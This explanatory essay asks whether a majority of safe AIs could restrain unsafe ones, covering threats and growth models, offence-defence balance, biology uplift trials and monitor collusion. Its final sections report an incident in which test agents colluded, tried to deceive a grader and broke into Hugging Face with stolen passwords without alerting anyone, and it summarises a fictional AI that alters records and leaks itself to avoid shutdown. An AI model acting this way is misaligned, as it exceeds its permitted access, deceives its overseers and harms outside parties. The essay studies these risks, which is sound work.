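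Threats can work because the prize isn't fixed. Christiano imagines that 1 per cent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half of it. The other 99 per cent can't copy this, because they have far more to lose. If we assume, for illustration, that they care only about their expected share, refusing leaves them with 99 per cent if the threat is a bluff and nothing if it isn't. They therefore do better to hand over half whenever they think the chance of destruction is above about 49 per cent. If the minority asks for only a tenth of the world, a 10 per cent chance of destruction is enough to make giving in the better choice. This calculation leaves out the fact that giving in encourages the next threat. Christiano has no firm view of how serious the problem is, but he can imagine it being "a big deal".

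Reckless agents can gain an advantage without threatening anyone. If a new technology would make its owner much richer but might kill everybody, an AI that doesn't care about survival will use it and a safe AI won't. Christiano thinks this matters little, because causing extinction by accident seems much harder than causing it on purpose. If so, deliberate destruction is the greater danger. In the comments, Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, pointed out that some people do want to kill everyone and could build AIs to do it. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage. The strategy-stealing argument is about agents competing for influence, so it doesn't cover an AI built only to destroy.

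A minority may also be better organised. Two AIs with precisely defined goals could agree on an exact compromise and act as one, whereas people who don't know what they want would struggle to write such a contract. The humans' 99 groups would then be less efficient than the single coalition they face. Christiano doesn't expect this to be a big problem. People can agree to share whatever they produce together, give each other votes over how to use it, or hold a lottery in which each group's chance of winning control matches its contribution. These arrangements work best among people who trust each other to behave decently if they win.

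The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which a minority wins allies through coordination and persuasion. An unsafe American AI called Agent-4 expects its makers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The copy and an unsafe Chinese AI set up a shared organisation so that neither can betray the other. In America, the president has to force one company to sell its computing power to a more careful rival. When officials have Agent-4 and the rival's AI test each other, the rival's AI correctly identifies Agent-4 as dangerous, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts enough suspicion on its accuser to leave human experts unsure. Agent-4 later publishes itself online and tells dozens of governments that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance.

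The story shows how the failures could reinforce one another, but it isn't evidence that they would. It assumes that AI's powers of manipulation would play a large part. It also makes Agent-4 more intelligent than its rival, so Agent-4's success doesn't show that a minority could win by organisation alone.

### How a small share can grow

The last of the eight failures is that people want things besides influence over the distant future. They spend most of what they have on food, houses, holidays and their children, and an unsafe AI need not spend anything on such things. Christiano's example is easy to work through. As an illustration, let the majority hold 99 units of resources and put a tenth of them, 9.9 units, into the contest, while the minority puts in its single unit. The minority's share of the contest is then

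1 ÷ (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9.2 per cent,

compared with the 1 per cent it started with.

Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, because whatever people do save for the long run can grow as fast as the AI's resources. After its initial gain, the AI stays at about 9 per cent. The majority might recover some of the loss by taxing those who save. Wei Dai found this too glib, because a single such loss could still deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

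Scruples could put the safe majority at a greater disadvantage, because they can slow its growth. An AI that is willing to steal, bribe and ignore safety rules may expand faster every year, and a safe AI can't copy it without ceasing to be safe. Suppose that the minority starts with 1 unit of resources and the majority with 99, and that the minority's resources keep doubling every 6 months and the majority's every 12. After t years the minority has 2²ᵗ units and the majority has 99 × 2ᵗ, so they are equal when 2ᵗ = 99, after about 6.6 years.

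| Years | Minority's resources | Majority's resources | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 2 | 16 | 396 | 4% |
| 4 | 256 | 1,584 | 14% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 6,336 | 39% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 25,344 | 72% |

In this example, a large initial majority delays the minority surprisingly little. If the minority started with 0.1 per cent of the resources, it would need only about three more years to catch up. The gap between the growth rates matters much more. If the minority started with its original share but doubled its resources every 11 months instead of every 6, it would take about 73 years to catch up.

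The example is deliberately unfavourable to the majority. Few organisations double in size every six months for six years. This one would have to grow almost ten-thousandfold while its much larger neighbours did nothing about it, and it would need to buy chips and electricity from them. Christiano expects people's scruples to be mostly compatible with gathering resources and defending themselves, though he isn't confident of that. If the scruples turned out to be a heavy burden, he thinks the assumption would probably fail unless the majority agreed to crush anyone unscrupulous.

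### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai also doubts that an AI can both defer to people and compete with one that doesn't. A safe AI accepts correction, so it has to respect its users' judgement, and its users make mistakes. They may fail to see that a certain technology will be vital in ten years, or reject a good plan because they can't follow it. An unsafe AI can plan decades ahead without asking anyone. Dai compares the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player can see the program taking the better squares but can't stop it without letting another program choose every move with the sole aim of winning.

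Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind than Dai supposed. The user would tell the AI to make money and keep the user in control of the proceeds, or to acquire influence that the user could direct later, rather than to start a car company. The AI would then use everything an unsafe AI would know about which resources are worth having. If the user had reason to think other AIs were gathering more useful resources, a safe AI that understood this would gather them too.

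Dai wasn't satisfied, and asked how an AI could rely on its user's judgement while also doing superhuman long-term planning. Christiano left the discussion before they had settled the question.

Christiano's reply shows that an AI can defer to people without asking them about every move. A company's owner can let a manager run it and still dismiss the manager, but the owner has to be able to tell when something has gone wrong. The broader the instruction, the less the user can check, and an AI that is secretly gathering influence for itself may look exactly like one that is gathering it for the user. People who want safe AIs to keep up with unsafe ones would therefore have to trust the safe ones further, which makes a mistake about their safety more harmful. People who supervise their AIs more closely would accept slower growth, and the second illustration suggests how large that disadvantage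 could become if the contest went on for years.

### Stopping a minority instead of copying it

Christiano ends by observing that a large majority coalition can stop a minority from doing something bad, which is simpler than competing with it on equal terms. A town, for example, can stop a gang of thieves without forming gangs of its own.

This fixes several of the failures. If an unsafe AI is growing faster because it cheats, the majority can confiscate its gains without cheating too. It can ban a reckless technology that it would never use itself. In the growth example, the unsafe AI has only 4 per cent of the resources after two years, so the majority could take its data centres away then with a small part of its own strength, rather than wait six years and fight an equal. A threat to destroy the world is also easier to deal with before the minority has the means to carry it out.

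However, stopping the minority requires things that copying it doesn't. Each of the 99 groups could pursue influence without talking to the others or even knowing that an unsafe AI existed. To stop the AI, somebody has to know about it, recognise what it is doing and reach it in time. Enough of the others also have to agree to act, and an AI that is good at persuasion will try to prevent that. The majority also needs safe AIs to do the work, so this option won't work if nobody knows how to build them.

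Agreement is difficult partly because everyone benefits from stopping the unsafe AI, whether or not they helped. Suppose that stopping it would take twenty times its own resources. The majority as a whole has ninety-nine times as much, but no single group has enough. Each group would prefer that the others contribute, and each might fear falling behind its ordinary rivals if it gave up about a fifth of what it had. The safe AIs cannot settle the matter among themselves either. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* notes that AIs that follow human intentions have to act as the humans controlling them decide.

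In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) expects that in many scenarios powerful good AIs would fail to stop bad ones, because people wouldn't trust the good ones enough, because the good ones would lack resources, or because attacking is easier than defending. Having a large majority of resources directly addresses only the second of these obstacles. It helps most against an unsafe AI that has to grow before it becomes dangerous, since the majority then has years to notice it and act. If an AI could do its damage from one small laboratory, the 1 per cent share it began with would be enough.

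## The case that one dangerous AI is enough

Some people think that a single dangerous AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, however many safe ones exist. In their view, it wouldn't need to grow first. It could have a tiny share of the world's computing power and be no more intelligent than the safe AIs around it, because it would need only one attack that nobody can undo. Even if the other 99 per cent of AIs were safe, well funded and usually vigilant, a lapse on a single day would be enough for that attack to succeed.

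This position holds only if some catastrophic harm is far easier to cause than to prevent. It is stronger if many unsafe AIs can try to cause that harm, and if each can target the weakest point in the defences.

### What the offence-defence balance measures

The offence-defence balance, a concept from security studies, compares what it takes to cause a harm with what it takes to prevent it. Vandalism favours offence because a brick is much cheaper than a window that can withstand it. A computer can encrypt a message instantly, but an eavesdropper without the key may never be able to read it, so encryption favours defence.

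The balance between attack and defence determines how large a safe majority has to be. Let R be the units of resources defenders need to stop an attack that uses one unit. If unsafe AIs have one unit and safe AIs have 99, the majority can stop the attack as long as R is below 99. If it can spare only a tenth of its resources for defence, R has to be below 9.9. For some attacks, R could be in the thousands. For example, an attacker needs to make a contagious pathogen only once, but defenders may have to protect billions of people from it.

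Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, say that offence has often won historically because of a "many-to-one" problem, in which defenders have to secure every weak point and an attacker needs to find only one. But a burglar who has to get past a fence, a guard and a safe has the opposite problem, so which side has the harder task depends on the attack.

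The balance between attack and defence also changes as technology does. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, warns that research meant for defence can help attackers. It describes how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than caution.

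Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but physicists didn't know that until they had done the research. In the imagined world, a ban on nuclear physics fails because someone leaks the secret or rediscovers it. Governments end up confiscating glass and batteries while extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy one city after another.

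Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- States have no reliable way to solve global problems together, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
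- People's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is a lower threshold than irreversible catastrophe.

The hypothesis directly challenges Altman's view that most people are good and can together contain the bad ones. In a vulnerable world, nearly everyone opposes the destruction but can't prevent it. To change that, safe AIs would have to police far better than states do now or produce a technology that makes the attack harmless.

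How much policing people need depends on how much harm one successful attack does. Bostrom describes a bomb with a yield of a few kilotons that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Most cities would probably survive. He then imagines a pathogen that takes the same effort to make but kills billions from a single release. In that case he expects civilisation to fall within a few years, and he notes that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. A police force that caught 95 per cent of such teams would prevent most of the damage from the bombs, but a single team it missed could still kill billions with the pathogen.

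Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody has grounds to be confident that it is false. A vulnerability can also close if people develop affordable protection. So his argument shows how a safe majority could fail, but whether it would fail depends on which technologies turn out to be possible. AI makes the question more pressing because it could give the apocalyptic residual the skill it has mostly lacked.

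### How small chances add up

Bostrom relies on the law of large numbers. If each person has a small chance of wanting to destroy a city, and enough people are able to, someone will almost certainly do it. The same reasoning applies to attacks by unsafe AIs.

Let q be the chance that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

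1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent per attempt, it is about 10 per cent. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the defenders have to limit each attempt to about one chance in 10,000.

The formula depends on the number of attempts, not on the proportion of AIs that are safe. If 99 per cent of AIs are safe, a population of 10,000 includes 100 unsafe ones, and a population of a million includes 10,000. When each unsafe AI makes one attempt with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the risk is about 10 per cent in the smaller population and almost 100 per cent in the larger one. A safe majority helps only if it reduces the number of attempts or their chance of success, and it has to reduce them further as the number of AIs grows.

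Unsafe AIs may also attack when their chances are poor. Barten and Martin describe a "blitz", in which an AI that has escaped from its laboratory attacks power grids, banks or communications without long preparation. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model facing replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. Such early attacks would make n larger and q smaller than in stories about an AI that waits until it can't lose.

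The formula leaves out learning. Defenders can learn from a failed blitz where they are weak. If q starts at 1 per cent and defenders cut it by a tenth after every failure, the total chance of a success stays below 10 per cent however many attempts follow. But attackers can learn from failures too, which would raise q, and defenders have no failure to learn from if the first attempt succeeds.

Deterrence could reduce the number of attempts. A criminal who expects to be caught may not try, and an AI that has something to lose may not either. Deterrence is much less likely to work on people who are willing to die, or on an AI that expects its developer to delete it soon.

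Attempts may also succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, all 100 attackers use the same method, which has a 1 per cent chance of working for everyone and a 99 per cent chance of working for nobody. The risk is then 1 per cent instead of 63. Real attempts probably lie between this case and complete independence. Nobody has measured q for a catastrophic attack, so these percentages illustrate how risk accumulates and are not forecasts.

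### One undefended domain

Barten and Martin recommend a "Swiss cheese" defence, in which several imperfect layers protect people because the holes in one layer rarely line up with those in the next. But they say this defence fails if attackers can win in one domain and winning there is enough to take over the world, however strong the defence is in every other domain. They call this the single domain theorem.

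In their example, an AI escapes from its training environment and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It fires the weapon once and threatens to do so again unless people obey. If this short sequence worked, excellent defences against propaganda or bank fraud wouldn't matter.

The "theorem" is closer to a definition than to a mathematical result, because if victory in one domain is sufficient for takeover, nothing else is necessary. But it is useful against the common mistake of judging defences by their average strength. If a single victory would be decisive in any of four domains, and attackers have a 20 per cent chance of winning in biology and a 0.1 per cent chance in each of the others, the overall risk is 20.2 per cent. Perfect defences in the other three domains would reduce it only to 20 per cent, whereas halving the risk in biology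 would nearly halve the total.

Attackers can also choose where to attack. Eli Tyre, quoted in Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that a conflict between AIs will tend towards weapons that are cheap or easy to build quietly and that favour the attacker, because attackers would choose those. If he is right, the balance between offence and defence that matters is the one least favourable to defenders.

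Barten and Martin give their own estimates for six domains. "Economic niches" are the jobs and markets, legal or not, where an AI could get resources.

| Domain | Balance today | What could help attackers | What could help defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours offence | Rapid creation of new pathogens | Faster detection; vaccines that spread from person to person |
| Cybersecurity | Moderately favours offence | Automated discovery of software flaws; AIs that copy themselves | Automatic repairs; mathematical proof that a program is secure |
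| Information, mass audiences | Unclear, perhaps favours offence | Propaganda on a huge scale | Automated checking of claims |
| Information, individuals | Unclear, depends on context | Arguments tailored to one person's weaknesses | AI advisers that detect manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on context | Better drones; new weapons of mass destruction | Surveillance; stronger buildings; lasers |
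| Economic niches | Uncertain | Resources earned or stolen | Safe AIs that occupy the niches first |

Barten and Martin call these assessments speculative, and Barten acknowledges that AI helped to write parts of the post. The table is best read as two people's judgement. Others disagree with parts of it, including Joshua Saxe on cybersecurity. Even if Barten and Martin's estimates are right, an advantage for offence would not necessarily be enough for a takeover.

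Barten and Martin conclude that the overall balance is uncertain, so the world might face an existential threat even if researchers knew how to align AI. Herd, commenting on their post, is more pessimistic. He argues that such defences could work against AI of roughly human ability but not against a superintelligence that invents new kinds of attack, and that they would add months or years of safety.

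### Herd's argument that striking first pays

Herd's own essay extends the position to AIs that never disobey. He assumes that researchers solve the technical problem and that AIs reliably follow orders. He expects the people who run AI projects to build AIs that obey them personally, because they like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's.

The first such AI probably won't be able to stop people from building others, except through sabotage that might start a nuclear war. More and more people therefore come to control AIs that can improve themselves. Eventually someone orders an AI to hide, build self-replicating factories underground or away from Earth, improve itself there and develop a weapon that works. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but whoever attacks first probably wins. Decent people hesitate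 to risk mass death, so the most vicious person is likely to attack first.

This is the "bad principal problem" on a global scale. Every AI in Herd's story accepts correction from its owner, so none of them is unsafe if safety means obedience. If safety requires a legitimate overseer, the attacker's AI is unsafe, but classifying it that way doesn't prevent the attack.

A crude model shows why more owners could make an attack more tempting. Ten owners share the world equally, and anyone who attacks either wins everything or loses everything. An owner who cares only about their expected share gains by attacking if their chance of winning is above 10 per cent, and with 100 owners that threshold falls to 1 per cent. Real people rarely think this way, and few would stake a tenth of an enormously rich world on a one-in-five chance of owning all of it. Commenters on *If we solve alignment, do we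 die anyway?* saw some hope in sharing rapidly growing wealth fairly, although one added that teenagers and other malcontents might attack anyway.

The premise that the first attacker wins is more doubtful than Herd's account suggests. During the Cold War, whether a first strike could win depended on whether the victim could still retaliate. Bostrom recounts that American war plans leaned much more towards a pre-emptive strike before the mid-1960s, when both superpowers acquired forces that could survive an attack. Missile submarines were especially useful because nobody could find and destroy them all at once. He imagines that if submarines had been easy to track, fear alone could have driven either side to strike. AIs with copies in many hidden places might be similarly hard to destroy. An attacker would then have to disable nearly all the copies at once or face retaliation, which would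 deter any attacker that wanted to benefit from winning.

Herd's argument also depends on the attacker catching up while hiding. A secret factory starts small, while the other owners' AIs keep improving with far more computing power. The attacker would have to grow much faster than everyone else without anyone noticing the chips, electricity and machinery this required. That might be possible if self-replicating factories worked well and the other owners had agreed to limit their own AIs. It would be much harder if thousands of AIs were looking for this kind of hidden growth.

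Another commenter objected that if one attack can defeat everybody and prevent new rivals, the first owner of such an AI could have used the same ability to stop AIs from spreading. If that was too difficult, the later attack should be difficult too. Herd replied that an act could be possible but so bloody that decent people would put it off until someone worse did it. But he changed his forecast in a later edit, writing that the first groups to control such AIs would probably try to stop others from getting them, even at considerable risk.

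Herd thinks people might survive with a handful of powerful AIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely. The repeated-attempts formula supports his caution. If each of nine owners has an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking in any year, the chance of at least one attack is about 9 per cent a year and 60 per cent over ten years. If there are 1,000 owners, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one attack is 63 per cent in the first year.

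His argument therefore doesn't establish that attackers would win, but it gives a reason to doubt that more AIs always means more safety. Brin and Altman rely on large numbers of AIs to keep each other in check. Herd would rather have a few AIs whose owners cooperate to prevent any more, which he suggests they could do by using their AIs to watch everyone else.

### Biology as the test case

Biology is the strongest example for the view that one dangerous AI is enough, because a contagious pathogen copies itself after release. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage, but they stress that AI's effect on the overall risk remains uncertain.

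Some of the evidence is worrying. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Researchers have used an AI model trained on biological data to design a heavily modified virus, although it infects only bacteria. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found that just 3 per cent had any safeguards. In 2025 several AI companies added protections to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

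But some experts believe that novices who know how to make a pathogen would still struggle to buy equipment, obtain controlled materials and carry out complicated procedures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the last of these obstacles in a real laboratory.

They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but involved a type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Participants received goals and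 safety training but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

The main test was whether participants could complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI gave no detectable advantage, but with so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

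Hong and colleagues found hints of a modest benefit elsewhere. Of the participants with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

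AI helps novices much more when the work isn't hands-on. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Almost 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

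The two experiments suggest that mid-2025 models removed much of the need for expert knowledge but little of the need for practical skill. This counts against the idea that a chatbot could turn any person with a grievance into a bioweapons maker. The experiments are weaker evidence about late-2026 models, which are far more capable. The trial also tested people who asked an AI for help, whereas a rogue AI with money might hire trained staff or a contract laboratory.

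Even a modest benefit matters if many people try. If AI raised q from 0.1 to 0.14 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would rise from about 10 to 13 per cent. Five complete beginners in the trial's comparison group did the core work in eight weeks with only the internet to guide them. However, they had a fully equipped laboratory, and what they made was a long way from a weapon.

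### Why each step gives defenders a chance

The best reply to the view that one dangerous AI is enough is that a catastrophe takes many steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. In a biological attack, someone has to choose a pathogen, get the DNA, grow the organism, test it, produce enough of it and release it without being caught. The pathogen then has to spread faster than people can respond.

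Bengio and colleagues group measures for societal resilience by when they help. Before an attack, companies that make DNA to order can check customers and screen requests for dangerous sequences. If an attack happens anyway, early detection, contact tracing and quarantine can slow it while essential services continue. Afterward, stockpiled medicines and vaccines can help people recover, and better international rules can make the next attack harder. AI can help by spotting outbreaks sooner and speeding up the search for treatments. Bostrom similarly suggests having a few closely monitored companies produce DNA as a service, so that nobody could buy a machine and make it in private.

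The defences don't need to be nearly perfect at any one step. If an attack has ten independent steps and the attacker is equally likely to complete each one, the chance of completing all ten is the chance of completing one, raised to the tenth power. The repeated-attempts formula then gives the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds |
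|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 45% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 94% |

If safe AIs reduce the attacker's chance of success at each step from 50 to 40 per cent, the overall risk falls from 9 per cent to 1 per cent. A safe majority could therefore defeat even a large number of attackers by making each step somewhat harder, without having to stop them all at any single step. But AI can also help attackers at every step. If it raises their chance from 50 to 60 per cent, the overall risk rises to 45 per cent, so small changes in the offence-defence balance have large effects in either direction.

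The steps also aren't really independent. An AI that is clever enough to deceive a DNA supplier may be clever enough to deceive a laboratory too, and rich attackers can skip some steps. In Barten and Martin's example of a successful defence, a fictional logistics AI passes its safety tests, secretly copies its core processes into related systems and exploits flaws in the control systems of partner warehouses to gain limited access. Security software detects the unusual traffic, a separate monitor flags how much computing power the AI is using, and people disconnect it before it can do harm. The layers work because they check for different signs and because the AI acts slowly. If every layer checked for the same signs, or the whole attack took an afternoon, the defence could fail.

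Nobody yet knows how well the real defences would work. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on whether such measures work against AI-enabled threats, and they consider the known spending on them small compared with investment in AI. Each company and government also has a reason to let others pay. Much of the protection fails if the AIs at the DNA supplier, the laboratory and the hospital detect something suspicious but don't report it.

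## Whether AIs would report and restrain one another

Critics of mutual oversight doubt that AIs would report or restrain one another. They expect capable AIs to side with one another against the people they work for, or to miss the same attacks because they share weaknesses. One partial test was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hundreds of AI agents worked on together for several days. Investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

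### The city of sociopaths

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that AIs "smart enough to matter" would probably collude. The website accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence. The page compares the situation to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. At first the sociopaths are split into factions that fight each other, which suits the children. The children also keep a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot, but this arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

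A reward for reporting plots might stop working as AIs become more capable. Suppose an unsafe AI cares only about its expected gain. It gets 1 unit for reporting a plot, 20 units for joining one that succeeds, and nothing for joining one that fails. Reporting is better if the plot's chance of success is below 5 per cent. If that chance rises to 30 per cent, people would have to offer more than 6 units. At some point people can't offer enough, because the plotters expect to get everything people own.

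The stakes are higher still if people use unsafe AIs to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to asking the sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers forever. Once the work succeeds, the unsafe AIs will never get another chance at power, so they have the most reason to collude just before they finish it.

Monitors don't easily solve the problem. A monitor has to be clever enough to understand every trick the other AIs might use, but an AI that clever might betray people itself. People also can't rely on overhearing a plot because, according to the site, AIs can already send each other secret messages even when their developers trained them separately. And if a monitor catches an AI cheating, people may not know how to fix that AI.

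This argument assumes that the overseers are themselves unsafe. Everyone in the city except the children is a sociopath, and the site is criticizing a plan for people who can't make one trustworthy AI and hope that several untrustworthy ones will keep each other in check. A share of the treasure wouldn't tempt a safe AI. The argument therefore weakens Brin's reciprocal accountability, which relies on rivalry rather than good intentions, more than it weakens the case for relying on a majority of AIs that really are safe. But it also applies to a majority that only looks safe, because a sociopath who expects to gain later has every reason to behave well until then.

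The plotters also have to trust one another. If 100 AIs know about a plot and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is only about 0.6 per cent. Human conspiracies often fail because someone who knows about them talks. For copies of one model, the chances are unlikely to be independent, because whatever leads one copy to keep quiet will probably affect the others in the same way.

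### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym when they attacked Hugging Face. In the test, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to break in. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

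Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these 198 noticed that it could leave notes in a shared store of software packages. Other agents found the notes and replied.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. They used records from about 1,300 agents, including the agents' written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and had sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

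The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that a grader would read their records and fail them for cheating, so they tried to deceive it. OpenAI used no such check, and they could simply have submitted the flags. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs but might help the rest learn something useful about the grader. One volunteer accepted "permadeath" after a coordinator made that a condition of going ahead.

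On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet and shared them. The agents were trying to learn how the grader worked from the company's private data. The next afternoon one of them ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and the attack spread quickly. According to OpenAI, agents eventually ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

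About 700 agents took part in the attack. Many of the other 500 had probably stopped running before it began, since the board had been active for over two days by then. Wijk and colleagues don't break down what those 500 did, so they can't all be counted as refusals. Participation is better measured among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90 per cent of which joined.

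The investigators describe only one agent that refused to take any part in the attack. It concluded that another agent was acting maliciously and that it should keep away. A second agent decided on ethical grounds not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen passwords. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

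The agents did restrain each other in some ways. They developed rules for vetoing a plan or putting it on hold, and later signed messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. When one agent asked the board's permission to email a researcher for access to private data, another vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person. The first agent obeyed, which prevented some harm. But most of the rules served to keep the group's project running smoothly, and nobody used them to stop the attack.

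No agent tried to alert a human. A search of all the records found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. A few took their concerns to the message board, as if it were the proper authority. One found a private key in a log and called for urgent containment, but addressed the call to the other agents.

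### How people found out

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had replaced two of the passwords after the break-in. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were probably the attackers.

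OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Agents had started leaving each other notes during training in May, and an internal team saw some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool detected agents probing the research network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and to an earlier message board, but advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the software store, and investigators found that an intruder had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the store, fixed that weakness and resumed testing on 7 July. The new message board appeared a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several signs of trouble.

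Ordinary security tools raised alarms where the agents did not, but people misjudged what the alarms meant. Cotra, giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### What the agents' silence proves

The agents' silence is striking even though they had no instructions to report. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting a human, the chance of none doing so would have been less than one in a thousand. Either the individual chance was far below 1 per cent or the agents' decisions weren't independent, and probably both. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the same internal research model, so their silence resembles one decision repeated by hundreds of copies.

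However, the comparison with sociopaths doesn't fit these agents well. Wijk and colleagues found little sign that they wanted to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic grader, and their stated aim was to pass a test. They also shared discoveries freely and seldom tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. An AI classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the grader and 21 wanted to help their peers, though the investigators didn't check these classifications closely. Still, the incident suggests that AIs can collude without being selfish. Sociopaths would fight over a chest of treasure because each wants it for himself, but agents willing to end their own runs for the group might not.

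OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training, which had taught its models to persist at hard tasks and to cooperate through an official tool for working in teams. Even without that tool, some agents had used improvised channels during training, and they sometimes earned rewards for breaking their task's limits. In one training run that helped to produce the research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Useful habits of persistence and teamwork had led the models to conspire with their copies, which OpenAI had not intended.

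These agents came from a leading developer with a large safety staff. The research model was never meant for release, but about 5 per cent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public uses, with some of its usual safeguards missing. OpenAI later found that its ordinary product instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The result is partly preliminary and comes from the company itself, but if it is right, the same model can be fairly safe in one setting and unsafe in another. A safe majority would therefore have to consist of running copies that are safe under the instructions and controls they actually have. Counting reputable developers, or models that passed a test in a different setting, could give the wrong answer.

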